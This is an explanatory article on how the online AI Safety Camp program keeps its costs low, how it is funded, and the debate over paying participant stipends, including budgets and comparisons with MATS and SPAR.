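# How AI Safety Camp Keeps Its Costs Low and Why It Has Struggled for Funding

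## What is AI Safety Camp, and who pays for programs like it?

AI Safety Camp (AISC) is a non-profit, part-time online program in which small teams work for about three months on a project meant to make advanced artificial intelligence less dangerous. It is mainly for students and people early in their careers, many of them new to the subject. The organisers have completed eleven runs, which they call editions, since 2018. They recruit for the field of AI safety, which covers technical research on getting AI systems to behave as people intend, work on laws and standards, and campaigns to stop companies from building more powerful systems. AISC accepts projects of all these kinds, on the principle that future AIs should be either reasonably safe or not built.

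### What a participant does

Each autumn the organisers publish the project proposals they have accepted, and people apply to join the teams. The person who proposed a project leads it, reads the applications, chooses the team and works with them. For edition 10, in early 2025, AI Safety Camp received 405 applications for 32 projects. Programs like this are easier to enter than the well-known fellowships. The *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), cleverhack's directory of ways into the field, repeats an estimate that part-time remote programs accept close to 20% of applicants, compared with 3–10% for selective full-time ones.

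Edition 11 began with an opening weekend on January 10 and 11, 2026. Teams then worked until April 19, meeting online once a week and setting their own hours, with final presentations scheduled for late April. Project leads had to put in at least 10 hours a week, and AI Safety Camp asked the same of everyone on a team. Two years earlier, for edition 9, it had asked for only 5. The hours are low so that people can fit the work around a degree or a job, in any time zone. Fourteen weeks at 10 hours comes to 140 hours each, or about three and a half weeks of full-time work. That is not long for research, and some teams continue after the official end.

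AI Safety Camp's projects vary widely. For edition 11, Adrians Skapars proposed to study when "probes", simple classifiers that monitor an AI model for worrying behaviour, fail on new data or on inputs designed to fool them. Joel Christoph wanted to simulate a market in permits for very large AI training runs, in which some companies misreport their activity and auditors do not catch everyone. Someone who goes by Dr Waku planned a YouTube channel of short videos on the risk of losing control of AI, with a first target of 1,000 subscribers. Ananthi Al Ramiah's team would study earlier public movements around technology, such as the one for car safety, then run survey experiments to see which messages raise public demand for responsible use of AI.

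Erik Leklem joined Al Ramiah's project from a career in national security and international affairs in the US government. He wrote on AI Safety Camp's appeal page for edition 12 that the camp had played a big part in pushing him towards full-time AI safety work. One purpose of the camp is to let people try the work for a few months, without leaving their jobs, and find out whether it suits them. The organisers call this side of the camp a talent funnel.

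They also call it an incubator, meaning that some projects should outlive the edition they started in. One that did is the AI Standards Lab, which works on technical standards for AI. AI Safety Camp's funding case for edition 11 includes a testimonial from Ariel Gil, who works at the Lab. He wrote that without the camp he would probably have entered the field full-time at least a year later, and that the European standards then close to completion would be a lot weaker. These claims are specific, but they are one person's guesses about what would otherwise have happened, offered in support of a fundraiser. AI Safety Camp reported that edition 10 led to published papers, resources for other researchers, and grants for follow-up work, and that some team members moved into full-time jobs in the field.

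### Who runs it

Linda Linsefors and Remmelt Ellen helped start the camp, and they ran its ninth edition by themselves in early 2024. Linsefors noted in AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* that this edition had the most participants (159) and the fewest staff (2) of any up to then. Ellen now coordinates the program with Robert Kralisch, who joined later, while Linsefors has returned to research and only advises.

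Kralisch handles the research proposals, and Ellen handles what the camp calls stop/pause projects, which aim to halt or restrict the development of AI. According to AI Safety Camp, in autumn 2025 Kralisch gave feedback on 31 proposals for the coming edition and accepted 19, while the number of stop/pause projects doubled to 10.

The two organisers put most of their effort into the proposals, before any team exists, and neither supervises the research. Everyone who applied on time to lead a project in edition 11 got at least one call with an organiser, then about three weeks to revise the plan in response to comments. The organisers judged only the revised version. They asked how success would make the world safer, whether a remote team could do the work in three months, what harm the project might cause, and whether the lead had the skill and time to finish it. They reject any project they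 expect to advance AI capabilities more than AI safety.

This work keeps organisers busy for much more of the year than participants. Linsefors's calendar for edition 10 had planning in August, applications from leads in September, work on proposals in October, team applications in November, interviews in December, and the camp itself from mid-January to mid-April. Organisers therefore have to start about five months before the teams first meet, and they need to be paid for that time.

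### Where the money comes from

AISC charges participants nothing and has nothing to sell, so it lives on gifts. This is normal for training programs in AI safety. What is less obvious from outside is how few large givers there are. Most of them have ties to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out where their money or their careers will do the most good, and a small program is likely to apply to the same handful of grantmakers year after year:

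- The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) is part of EA Funds, which pools donations and has fund managers decide on applications. It became known for small grants to individuals and young projects working on long-term risks.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Several recommenders study the applicants and advise on who should get how much.
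- Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest funder in the field. Its money comes mostly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Established institutions are among its grantees, for example CoRe Safe AI, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University.
- The FTX Future Fund gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It opened in February 2022 and was finished by that November, when the exchange went bankrupt.

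The camp had received a total of $600,000 from the Future Fund, EA Funds and SFF by July 2022, nearly half of it from the Future Fund, according to EA Forum's *AI Safety Camp*.

The alternative to grantmakers is private donors, whom the camp reaches mostly through Manifund, a website where people post projects and ask the public for a specific sum. Each appeal has a minimum as well as a goal. *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen's appeal in early 2026, set the minimum at $20,000. If pledges had fallen short of that by the deadline, the donors would have kept their money and the camp would have received nothing. Grantmakers usually decide once and in private, whereas Manifund donors can see who else has given, and they argue with the organisers in the comments.

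### Restricted and unrestricted money

The conditions on a program's funding matter as well as the amount. A restricted grant must be spent on a stated purpose. If a foundation awards a grant for stipends, which are fixed payments towards participants' living costs, the organisers agree to spend it on stipends when they accept it. If they use it for their own salaries, they break that agreement, and a registered charity may also break the law. This is true even if, without those salaries, no one would be left to send out the stipends. Organisers can spend unrestricted money wherever it is most needed.

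Donors have fair reasons to restrict how their gifts are used. Someone who believes in technical research may not want to pay for activism, and the reverse is just as common. AI Safety Camp has tried to accommodate these preferences by letting donors on the site Every.org direct their money to a subject area, the organisers' future salaries, or whatever the organisers thought best. Choosing a subject area required a gift of at least $5,000, because smaller earmarks were not worth the overhead. When the total stood at $20,000, two donors had given $15,000 of it for stop/pause projects and one had given $5,000 without conditions.

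SFF had promised to match donations to that appeal dollar for dollar, and its share was also earmarked for specific uses in the coming edition, namely stipends for participants in low-income countries, teams' expenses, and a $10,000 rise in salaries. The organisers expected to put most of the unrestricted gifts into runway, the time a program can keep going on the money it already has. Runway lets them promise a next edition before anyone has paid for it, but a donor who wants a particular project to happen has little reason to fund it.

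AI Safety Camp can run without money for stipends, but a shortage of salary money threatens the program itself. When the camp invited project leads for edition 11, it had no funds for stipends and said that any late grant would go only to people in low-income countries. The edition still went ahead, though some people presumably never applied or had less time for their project than they would have liked. Without salaries, the organisers have to find other jobs, and the camp warned in January 2024 that a program is hard to restart once they have left.

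Ellen has also complained that the camp's funding is uneven. In some years the camp got by on very little, he wrote, and in others a large grant or a rush of donations suddenly arrived. He considers editions 3 and 4 the weakest the camp has run. Both had very small budgets, but he also mentions his own burnout during edition 3 and the sudden move online when COVID struck during edition 4, so lack of money was not the only problem. He asks funders for stability, so that organisers can plan an edition knowing they can pay for it.

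### Edition 12, and the puzzle

The twelfth edition is going ahead. On November 4, 2026, cleverhack listed November 13 as the opening date for team applications and November 29 as the deadline, about a week later than the year before. If the rest of the calendar holds, project leads will pick their teams in December and start work with them in mid-January 2027.

AI Safety Camp has often warned that it might close, but it has kept running. In June 2023 the organisers froze a year's worth of salary for three staff, and their operations coordinator had left by the time they published their funding case for edition 10. In January 2024 they published a post titled "This might be the last AI Safety Camp", and enough donors came forward for the camp to continue. A year later Kralisch, who writes on the forum LessWrong as nonmali, shared another appeal, titled "We don't want to post again 'This might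 be the last AI Safety Camp'". In March 2026 he was raising money again.

AISC's tenth edition cost $189,000, including salaries and stipends, which is small by the standards of the field. MATS, the best-known research program in AI safety, gives each participant $1,250 a week to live on and $2,000 a week for computing over twelve weeks. AISC therefore ran 32 projects for about what MATS allots to five participants. This shows how little money was at stake each time the camp nearly closed, though the programs aren't directly comparable in value because MATS participants work full-time and AISC's do not.

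The camp seems to have a good reputation. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, wrote in November 2024, "By all accounts they are the gold standard for this type of thing." The organisers have repeatedly put that line at the top of their appeals. Mowshowitz was mostly reporting other people's opinions, but he added that if he were going to back a talent funnel, he would start with this one.

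AI Safety Camp is cheap to run and people in the field speak well of it, but it has repeatedly come close to closing. The organisers say people are mostly surprised to hear that it has no money, and in 2024 they believed that donations would follow if more people knew. One commenter on that year's appeal, admitting that this might be cynical, put the chance that funders had turned the camp down "for some good reason" at more than 30%. A year later, a donor on Manifund wrote that he could not see why others weren't excited to fund it. Ellen, who has helped run the camp since its first edition, replied that the organisers were often confused by it too.

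## How does the camp run at such low cost?

AI Safety Camp's organisers do not pay for most of the main expenses of a training program: rooms, flights, senior supervisors, and staff hours spent choosing people. Moving the camp online removed some of these costs. The camp avoids others because project leads and participants contribute their own time. The organisers also worked without pay for one edition.

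### No venue

The early camps had a residential part. For edition 3, in April 2019, teams planned to work online for several weeks and then meet for nine days near Madrid. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), a write-up of that round's grants, lists $25,000 for the event and includes some concerns about it. Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who recommended the grant, had read reviews suggesting that personal conflicts at earlier camps had badly affected many participants. Nicole Ross, who worked on grants at the Centre for Effective Altruism, warned that harassment could happen at any residential program and is hard to handle well.

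The camp has stayed online since COVID interrupted edition 4. Running online eliminated the venue, travel and food, and most of the work of looking after people living together. Participants now supply their own desk, computer and internet connection.

Teams that wanted to work together in person could still do so at someone else's expense. In its call for project leads for edition 10, AI Safety Camp mentioned the EA Hotel, a residence for people working on projects linked to effective altruism. The hotel's staff had told the organisers that they would very likely accept camp participants as residents, and project leads could favour applicants willing to join them there.

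It is unclear how much teams lose by never meeting in person. The organisers evidently thought it might matter, because they said in their appeal for edition 10 that they might restart the in-person version if they had enough money. They also hoped an outside evaluation would compare the two formats. The camp commissioned that evaluation, Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, but Arb tracked the careers only of people from editions 4 to 6, partly because all three were virtual and so easier to study together. It therefore had no in-person group for comparison.

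### Project leads instead of mentors

Many research programs depend on experienced researchers to mentor newcomers. Good mentors are scarce, and programs have to compete for the best-known ones. The 2019 AI Safety Camp also used outside experts, who helped refine the proposals. The camp now instead takes open applications from anyone who wants to lead a project, a format it began moving to around edition 8, in 2023.

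Linsefors defended the format in the comments on AI Safety Camp's January 2024 appeal. She admired MATS but thought it could not grow much, because it draws its mentors from a small pool of well-known people. She wrote that after MATS has taken the top mentors and students, dozens of people who could mentor and hundreds who are worth mentoring remain.

She also addressed the worry about inexperienced leads guiding inexperienced teams. She thinks a lead only has to propose a project, write a plan and carry it out with other people, which is much easier than being a general mentor. The camp makes up for some of the missing experience by helping with the plan and requiring leads to take an active part in the work. This takes more of their time than a mentor would usually give, but in return they get help with a project they already wanted to do.

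The bar for leading a project is fairly low. For edition 11, AI Safety Camp asked for a project idea and "some research experience". Tristan Williams, who led a project in edition 9, doubted that he had enough experience to lead one at SPAR, another part-time research program. He commented on AI Safety Camp's appeal for edition 11 that the camp had judged his application largely on the idea.

The camp trained some of its leads itself. Karl von Wendt took part in 2022 and led a team in 2023, and Orpheus Lummis took part in 2024 and led a team in 2025. Chris Leong, a participant in 2020, later led a project on using AI to give wise advice. He reported that the team had changed his research direction for the better, and that weekly meetings made him finish work he would otherwise have put off. So leads get something in return for their time, although the benefits Leong describes would be hard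 to price.

The camp does use some senior researchers' time. In edition 10, Abram Demski, an established AI alignment theorist, gave his team a talk most weeks and met each of its four other members individually. Two of them became co-authors of his paper, according to AI Safety Camp's list of that edition's outputs. Demski's role was close to that of a MATS mentor. However, most leads are much less well known, and the organisers can announce an edition without first recruiting a roster of people like him.

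Habryka, who had recommended the 2019 grant, later thought the quality of the project leads had fallen markedly. An alumnus of edition 6, which had established mentors, looked briefly at the edition 9 projects and was surprised to find them no worse on average than those in his own edition. He was not a neutral judge, since he had given the camp €5,000.

### Choosing the teams

In its appeal for edition 10, AI Safety Camp said that project leads now interview applicants to their teams, and the organisers help them prepare questions specific to their project. Before this change, the organisers spent more time on team applications than on any other part of running the camp. Reviewers often could not tell whether an applicant suited a project that needed particular skills. Leads usually can, because they know who they would want to work with for three months.

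If each of edition 10's 405 applications took half an hour to read and discuss, one organiser would need about 200 hours to review them all, or five weeks of full-time work. Split among 32 leads, the work comes to a little over six hours each. The leads' decisions are probably better informed too, so this saving seems to have little downside for the program.

AI Safety Camp also reduces paperwork by using one document as the lead's application, the advertisement for team members and the team's initial plan. In its project plan template, the camp tells leads to write for a potential applicant and to open with a summary of 50 to 200 words, which the organisers can reuse when they promote the project. The final version goes on the camp's website.

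Leads have a lot of freedom over team size. In edition 10, the camp listed 23 people on a project about how AI models process numerical data over time, and three on a project about learning patterns in simple simulated environments. The larger team presumably gave its lead more work, but it added little to the organisers' workload.

### A minimum standard for projects

Linsefors explained that the camp accepts every project that meets a minimum standard rather than filling a fixed number of places, so the organisers never have to rank a good proposal against a slightly better one. She was strictest when judging whether a project could cause harm.

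Not ranking proposals saves time, but Linsefors would probably defend the policy even if it didn't. She described her approach as "lets try everything". She thinks there is a significant chance that nobody has yet thought of the solution to alignment, and that people have to follow their own ideas to find it.

Applicants then have to do some of the judging. The camp requires each plan to contain enough information for people to decide whether to join, and Linsefors argued that participants are adults who can make that choice. Leong, though grateful to the camp, thought this expected too much of people new to the field. At least one participant in edition 8 told the organisers that they regretted joining and could have learned more by doing something else.

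The share of proposals the organisers reject seems to depend partly on how much time they have. For edition 9, they rejected a third of the proposals for restricting AI development and a fifth of the rest. They said that as volunteers they had to settle for a quick assessment, and they listed not being selective enough as one way the next edition could go wrong. Two years later, Kralisch, who was paid, rejected nearly two in five of the research proposals he assessed, though a weaker batch of proposals could also explain the change. For edition 12, Ellen has promised to check the assumptions behind each project more rigorously, which will take up some of the time that the minimum standard saves.

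### Part-time participants and cheap tools

Participants keep their jobs or continue their degrees, so the camp does not have to replace their income. A full-time program that paid nothing would mostly attract people with savings. AI Safety Camp can offer a small stipend, or none, and still fill its teams.

Participants give up evenings and weekends to make this possible, and the research suffers too. In the discussion under the January 2024 appeal, a critic estimated that one team had spent 24 person-weeks on a post that he found slightly weaker than what he had produced in nine weeks. A member of that team replied that the true figure was more like 12 to 15. Most of the team were beginners who needed much of that time to learn the subject, and this member had found it difficult to do research part-time. The slower research matters less if, as the organisers say, most of the camp's value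 comes from what people learn.

The camp's tools cost almost nothing. Leads write their plans in Google Docs and apply through a form on Airtable, an online database. The organisers allowed $2,000 for software and similar expenses in both their smallest and their largest budget for edition 10, and the rest of the smallest budget was for salaries.

### How many people the organisers handle

The first eight editions had 74 teams and 251 participants in total, or about nine teams and 31 people per edition. Edition 9 had only two organisers for at least 130 participants, more than half the total for the first eight.

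| Edition | Year | Applications | Projects | Participants | Organisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2023 | 219 | 14 | 52 | 3 |
| 9 | 2024 | 222 | 26 | 130 or 159 | 2 |
| 10 | 2025 | 405 | 32 | – | 3 |
| 11 | 2026 | – | 27 | – | 2 |

The application numbers for 2023 and 2024 come from AI Safety Camp's funding case for edition 10. The organisers later said that the 405 applications for edition 10 were a rise of 65%, which would put edition 9 at about 245, so the 222 given for edition 9 may be an early count. AI Safety Camp gave the number of teams for edition 8, but a critic counted the 52 participants. The three organisers are the staff whose salaries the camp froze that June. The 27 projects for edition 11 are the public ones on *11th edition*, AI Safety Camp's page for team applicants.

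The two participant figures for edition 9 probably differ because one leaves out the project leads. The January 2024 appeal gave 130 participants in 26 projects, while the announcement at the end of the edition gave 159 participants. Arb Research described the 130 as participants other than leads. The camp had opened applications for 29 projects, and adding one lead for each would bring the total to exactly 159. This is only an inference, and the three projects missing from the January count weaken it slightly.

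Edition 9 grew this much because an extra project requires little from the organisers beyond the time they spend on its proposal. Two people can still handle only a limited number of proposals. Before edition 11, the organisers estimated that they could host 25 projects by themselves and 35 with a third organiser.

### Paid and unpaid organisers

Edition 9 is the only one that clearly ran on volunteer work. After the salary freeze of June 2023, Linsefors and Ellen decided to run one more edition unpaid. They still had grant money for participants' stipends but could not spend it on themselves. Running an edition takes at least four months of work from each of two people, which would have cost $56,000 at the $7,000 a month they budgeted for an organiser.

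They did not intend to stay unpaid. After edition 9, Ellen wrote that back pay would be reasonable, since the two of them had earned nothing from a camp of about 150 people. In mid-2024 he reported that they had found money for back pay and for edition 10 salaries, but he did not say how much of the unpaid work the back pay would cover.

The camp budgeted for paid organisers in editions 10 and 11, and its appeal for edition 12 again listed salaries among the basic costs. Volunteering therefore explains how the camp got through one bad year, but the program would be cheap even with paid organisers. Edition 9 is not a good guide to the normal cost of a camp, because the organisers used up their savings to run it and said they could not do so again.

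### What thin staffing costs

The organisers' cheapest budget for edition 10 paid for eight months of work in total, or between five and six working days for each of about 30 projects. They said they would do the minimum needed to get the program started. They would not support teams continuously once the projects were under way, and they would have no time to evaluate or improve the camp. A fuller version, with three people working six months each, would have included some of this work. In January 2024 they were even considering getting the leads started over two and a half months and leaving the rest to them.

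Some of the harm from understaffing comes before the teams meet. Linsefors said that if the camp had enough staff, the organisers could do more to help leads improve their projects. Critics of the projects and defenders of the camp might agree on this, since better proposals need more attention from organisers who have little to spare.

Follow-up with participants has suffered as well. In 2019 the camp told the LTFF that it sent participants questionnaires straight after each camp and again at regular intervals. In 2024 Linsefors said the organisers had been too short of staff to do a proper follow-up study. She wrote that they hired Arb largely to test their own beliefs about the camp.

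The organisers' own records had gaps. When they published the funding case for edition 10, an alumnus pointed out that they had left out a grant that followed from his project, which was for $125,000. He also knew of more alumni at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, than the camp had listed. Ellen later counted six, including both co-founders, and said that going through everyone's LinkedIn profile was on his to-do list. These omissions made the camp look less successful than it was in a document meant to persuade donors.

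According to the same funding case, Linsefors and Ellen were researchers who were "a little worn out from running operations", and a third staff member would make the program more sustainable.

The camp depends heavily on the people who run it, and part of its low cost comes from their experience, which it would lose if they left. In the discussion under the January 2024 appeal, Linsefors wasn't sure whether someone else could take her place if she had to find other work. Her role needed both organising skill and knowledge of AI safety, and most people who have both are busy. A newcomer would also need more hours at first, whereas she and Ellen had run so many camps together that they could do it quickly. After the money for edition 10 arrived, an organiser wrote in the comments on AI Safety Camp's announcement that the two of them knew they could "rely on each other", and offered ten-to-one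 odds that the edition would happen.

It did happen, but Linsefors stopped organising afterwards. Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, wondered whether the camp was caught in a vicious cycle, with organisers leaving for lack of funding and funders holding back for lack of organisers. Linsefors said she left because she was tired of organising and wanted to do other things, which she called normal for her. After running the same event a couple of times, she stops feeling inspired by it and finds it very draining to continue. She said nothing was wrong with the camp and she would be sad if it ended.

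Chen's theory may still be partly right. A year earlier, Linsefors had warned that she would probably quit after one more attempt at a camp if the appeal raised only its minimum. Funding could keep her from having to leave, though it could not make her enjoy running the same program indefinitely.

Her departure left Kralisch alone to assess the research proposals, which make up most of the camp. The organisers had hoped to recruit a third person to help him and to work on events. They said they could pay for one if the edition 11 appeal reached $70,000, but it raised $45,115. In a later appeal on Every.org, AI Safety Camp wrote that it was still "missing someone like Linda" and would start recruiting if donations for that purpose passed $40,000. For edition 12, Ellen again made hiring another organiser conditional on reaching the higher of two fundraising goals, treating the position as an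 expense the camp could postpone.

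## What does an edition cost, and are stipends worth paying?

AI Safety Camp has published budgets for editions 10, 11 and 12, each with a cheap version and at least one more expensive version. For editions 10 and 11, stipends account for most of the difference in cost.

| Edition | Sum | What it pays for | Stipends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, lean | $58,000 | Two organisers for four months ($56,000), software ($2,000) | None |
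| 10, full | $313,000 | Three organisers for six months ($126,000), software ($2,000) | $185,000 |
| 11 | $15,000 | Help for 10 projects, but no official edition | None |
| 11 | $40,000 | Two organisers, 25 projects | None |
| 11 | $70,000 | Three organisers, 35 projects | None |
| 11 | $300,000 | Three organisers, 40 projects | $230,000 |
| 12 | Up to $126,000 | Salaries, up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing | None listed |
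| 12 | $126,000 to $180,000 | Runway, and a search for another organiser | None listed |

AI Safety Camp gave the total cost of each version of edition 10, but for edition 11 it gave the amounts it wanted to raise on top of at least $21,000 left over from earlier camps. At the $40,000 tier, the organisers would therefore have had about $61,000 to spend, or $30,500 each for Ellen and Kralisch. That total is only slightly more than the lean budget for edition 10.

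The $15,000 tier was meant to keep the organisers from leaving. Together with the leftover money, it would have given each of them $18,000, which they thought would mean they didn't need to find new jobs in 2025. In return, they offered to support ten projects, perhaps through an informal event for alumni, and to bring back the full camp when grantmakers had more money.

For edition 12, AI Safety Camp counts everything up to $126,000 as basic costs. The upper figure of $180,000 is exactly twice Ellen's $90,000 goal on Manifund. SFF had promised to match donations there, so the $126,000 and the $180,000 probably both include matching money. If 27 teams, as many as in edition 11, each used their full $1,000 for tools and computing, $99,000 of the $126,000 would be left. At $7,000 a month, that would pay each of two organisers for about seven months, compared with four in the lean budget for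 edition 10. Seven months is probably more realistic, given how long the preparations take.

Edition 10 ended up costing $189,000, almost exactly midway between its two budgets. Across 32 projects, that is about $5,900 each.

In the edition 11 tiers, stipends add little to the size of the camp. Going from $40,000 to $70,000 would have added ten projects, at $3,000 each, while going from $70,000 to $300,000 would have added only five, at $46,000 each. Judging stipends by the cost of each added project is harsh, because they are supposed to help people on all 40 teams. The organisers said that paying participants would reduce the organisers' own workload and let them host more projects, but they did not explain how. Perhaps they expected to spend less time replacing people who quit.

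### The cost per participant

The organisers assumed 40 leads and 125 team members in the full budget for edition 10. That comes to about $1,900 per person, made up of $1,120 in stipends and $780 for everything else. They did not say how many people the lean version would serve. If it served the same 165 people, it would cost about $350 per person.

In the discussion under the January 2024 appeal, an organiser put the cost at $600 to $3,000 per participant. Those figures match a calculation by Arb Research, which divided yearly budgets of $60,000 to $300,000 by an assumed 100 participants. Edition 9 had at least 130, so the range is probably too high at both ends.

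The organiser gave this range while checking an alumnus's guess that the camp was about 50 times cheaper than MATS, which the organiser guessed cost around $50,000 per person. On that figure, the full version of edition 10 would be about 26 times cheaper than MATS, or about 64 times cheaper with the same three organisers but no stipends. The alumnus's guess is therefore reasonable for a camp that pays its organisers properly but doesn't pay its participants.

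MATS participants also put in far more hours. If they work 40 hours a week for twelve weeks, MATS costs about $104 per hour of participants' work. The full version of edition 10 would cost about $14 per hour, so by this measure MATS costs about eight times as much, rather than 26 times.

### Who gets a stipend

A project lead can receive $1,500 and a team member $1,000. AI Safety Camp explained when it invited leads for edition 10 that these amounts cover the whole program. Participants have to say that the money would help their work, but the camp does not otherwise check whether they need it.

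An AI Safety Camp stipend is closer to a contribution towards expenses than to a salary. For someone who works 10 hours a week for 14 weeks, $1,000 comes to about $7 an hour, or $71 a week. A lead who works the same hours gets just under $11 an hour. An organiser on $7,000 a month earns about $40 an hour for full-time work, and the MATS living allowance comes to about $31 an hour.

Administration fees add 9% to the cost of stipends. The $230,000 for stipends in the edition 11 budget includes about $19,000 in fees, more than the organisers sought for the entire $15,000 tier. The $185,000 for edition 10 excludes fees, which would have brought the total to about $202,000 at the same rate.

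If there isn't enough money for everyone who asks, the camp pays leads first, then team members in low-income countries, then the remaining team members. Putting leads first makes sense because a project can usually survive losing one team member, but might not survive losing its lead. Linsefors explained the preference for low-income countries in AI Safety Camp's announcement at the end of edition 9, writing that a little money goes a long way for participants there.

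Stipends have become harder to get. SFF had earmarked $99,000 for stipends at edition 9, and the camp had spent all or nearly all of it by April 2024. In mid-2024, Ellen commented on AI Safety Camp's appeal that the camp had money for some stipends in low-income countries, but that the rest would depend on donations. The organisers were still asking for stipend money in December 2024, a month before edition 10 began. They then restricted stipends to low-income countries.

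When AI Safety Camp invited leads for edition 11, it had no stipend money in hand and had also stopped promising leads priority over participants in poorer countries. SFF's matching pledge later helped a little. When the camp's Every.org appeal stood at $20,000, the match left $10,000 after the salary rise, enough for at most nine team members' stipends, before any team expenses.

### How many people asked in edition 10

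Ellen said the camp offered $1,000 each to 42 participants from low-income countries in edition 10. It turned down 81 other requests, presumably from people in richer countries.

These numbers do not quite match the edition 11 appeal, in which the organisers put edition 10 stipends at no more than $36,000 for leads and $28,000 for team members in low-income countries. They would have needed up to $78,000 for the remaining team members. But 42 stipends of $1,000 come to $42,000 before fees, 50% more than the $28,000 maximum.

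If the three sums include the 9% fee, they work out to about 22 leads, 26 team members in low-income countries and 72 other team members. That is 120 people, close to the 123 in Ellen's count. The two sources therefore roughly agree on how many people asked, but differ on who belongs in which group.

Ellen may have included leads in the 42, but then about 16 of them would have to be leads living in low-income countries. That is half of all the leads in that edition, which seems high. The sums in the appeal may also have been an early estimate. Stipends took up between a third and 43% of the $189,000 that edition 10 cost, depending on which figures are used, well below the 59% in the full budget.

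### The case for spending the money elsewhere

A former participant who has raised money for AI safety groups in Hungary argued during edition 10 that stipends were not essential. The camp recruits people who already want to work in AI safety, and there are plenty of them, many highly motivated. The former participant thought that enough of them would join without a stipend, that organisers' salaries were a much better use of the money, and that any surplus could go into runway.

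The former participant had taken a stipend of about $900 in edition 9 for a little extra security while waiting to hear whether a grant would cover the next ten months' salary. The grant came through, but the former participant kept the stipend, partly because donating it back to the camp would not have been tax-deductible. A weakness of paying everyone who asks is that people may honestly think they need the money when they apply and later find that they don't.

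Limiting stipends to low-income countries does not fully solve this. The former participant gave the example of a Cambridge student who struggles to buy groceries and might benefit more from $1,000 than a student in a poor country whose parents can help. Ellen thought the rule was still fairly well targeted, because a handful of the 42 people had emailed to say that money was tight, and he guessed that most of the others could use the stipend to focus on their projects.

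If each of the 123 requests took fifteen minutes to check, the work would take about 31 hours and cost around $1,200 at an organiser's rate, little more than one stipend. Judging the requests would be harder, because the organisers would have to assess the finances of people in many countries, mostly from what those people told them.

In January 2025, in the comments on Ellen's *We don't want to post again "This might be the last AI Safety Camp"* (2025), John Salter wrote that he suspected stipends made up more than 80% of the camp's cost and brought less than 20% of the benefit. Linsefors calculated that they were 76% of the cost of the fully funded version of edition 11. She agreed that they probably brought not much more than 20% of the value, and called them the "least cost effective part".

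If she is right about both percentages, a dollar spent on the rest of the camp does about thirteen times as much good as a dollar spent on stipends. That average is of limited use because it includes the first $40,000 for organisers, without which there is no edition. Once the camp has paid them, it is choosing between stipends and things like a third organiser or more runway, and the difference in value is probably smaller.

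Linsefors made a similar point when she wrote that stipends could be less necessary than other costs but "still worth paying". She thought stipends for participants in low-income countries were probably cost-effective, but for everyone else she would rather save the money for future camps.

The organisers and their critics therefore agree on more than a reader would guess from the $300,000 budget. Linsefors said stipends were in the budget in case a donor wanted to pay for them, and she invited such donors to earmark their gifts. In the comments on the forum version of AI Safety Camp's edition 11 appeal, an organiser called reserving stipends for particular types of project "rather burdensome administratively" but was open to it if more people would get paid.

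Donors do not always share the organisers' priorities. SFF restricted $99,000 to stipends for edition 9. Without that restriction, the money would have covered the $56,000 in salaries in a lean budget, with $43,000 left over.

### What the money might change

The organisers give two main reasons for paying stipends. They say that accepting a stipend makes people more likely to see the project through, and that the money lets young researchers concentrate on their project without taking on extra paid work.

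The first reason is plausible for people who feel obliged to earn what they receive. It would be stronger if participants lost the money when they dropped out, but the organisers did not mention this condition in their appeal. Other measures can also keep people working on a project, such as the weekly meetings that Leong found very useful.

Leong did say that his stipend made him less stressed about money and let him focus more on making progress. That supports the second reason, although he was thanking the organisers on a fundraising page when he said it. Tristan Williams, another former lead, commented on the same page that there was "some reasonable doubt that stipends make sense". He was much more certain that the camp should be able to pay its organisers.

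How much paid work a stipend can replace depends on where the recipient lives. In an expensive city, $71 a week would rarely let someone give up one shift a week for all 14 weeks. Where wages are low, it might replace a part-time job. This is a better argument for the low-income rule than the claim that people in poorer countries need the money more, because it holds even if some recipients aren't poor, as long as $1,000 buys more of their time.

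### Who stays away without a stipend

The camp has run without stipends before, and Ellen agreed that the online version had worked fine that way. SPAR is a larger example. Its notice for recruiting mentors, *Mentor*, describes it as a "virtual, part-time, volunteer research program" in which mentees work 5 to 20 hours a week for three months. According to Kairos, which runs SPAR, the autumn 2025 round had 309 mentees on 80 projects. SPAR then offered more than 130 for spring 2026.

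SPAR does not need stipends to fill its places, but it offers mentees an experienced mentor, which AI Safety Camp mostly doesn't. On its page for applicants, SPAR also mentions a chance to present their work to people from well-known AI safety organisations, with prizes totalling $7,000 the year before. People may be more willing to work unpaid in exchange for these benefits.

SPAR also asks less of the mentors who run its projects, who can commit as little as two hours a week, while AI Safety Camp requires at least 10 from its leads. SPAR's success is therefore better evidence that team members will work without a stipend than that leads will. The $36,000 limit in edition 10 implies that 22 to 24 of the 32 leads had asked for a stipend.

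Ellen responded to the comparison with SPAR by saying he did not know how many of its participants came from low-income countries. Kairos has since reported that the 309 mentees lived in 55 countries, so a volunteer program can attract people from many places. The number of countries doesn't show how many mentees lived in poor ones, or how many of those had savings or family support.

There is no sign in AI Safety Camp's application numbers that uncertainty about stipends kept many people away. Before edition 10, the organisers warned that team members outside lower-income countries might get no stipend, and applications still rose by 65%. Edition 11 had fewer projects than edition 10, but the organisers had planned for only 25 because they were short of staff, so the drop does not show that project leads lost interest without a stipend.

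Totals like these don't show whether the mix of applicants has changed. If ten people who need a stipend stay away and ten who don't need one apply in their place, the number of applications stays the same. To detect such a change, the camp would have to compare applicants' countries and circumstances from one edition to the next, and even then it would miss people who didn't apply because they read that there were no stipends.

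The effect of stipends on dropout would be easier to study. In edition 10, 42 people who asked for a stipend got one and 81 did not. If a much larger share of the 81 quit, that would be some evidence that stipends keep people in the program. The comparison would be rough because the two groups lived in different countries, but the organisers would need little more than a list of who finished, which nobody seems to have published.

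Even without that list, we can work out how much difference stipends would have to make. For edition 11, the organisers expected a third organiser to cost $30,000 and make room for ten more projects. At about four people per project, as in the full budget for edition 10, that is roughly 41 extra participants at about $730 each. Forty-two stipends cost about $46,000 with fees. The camp would have paid $1,090 for each person it kept if all the recipients would otherwise have dropped out, and about $4,400 if only a quarter would have.

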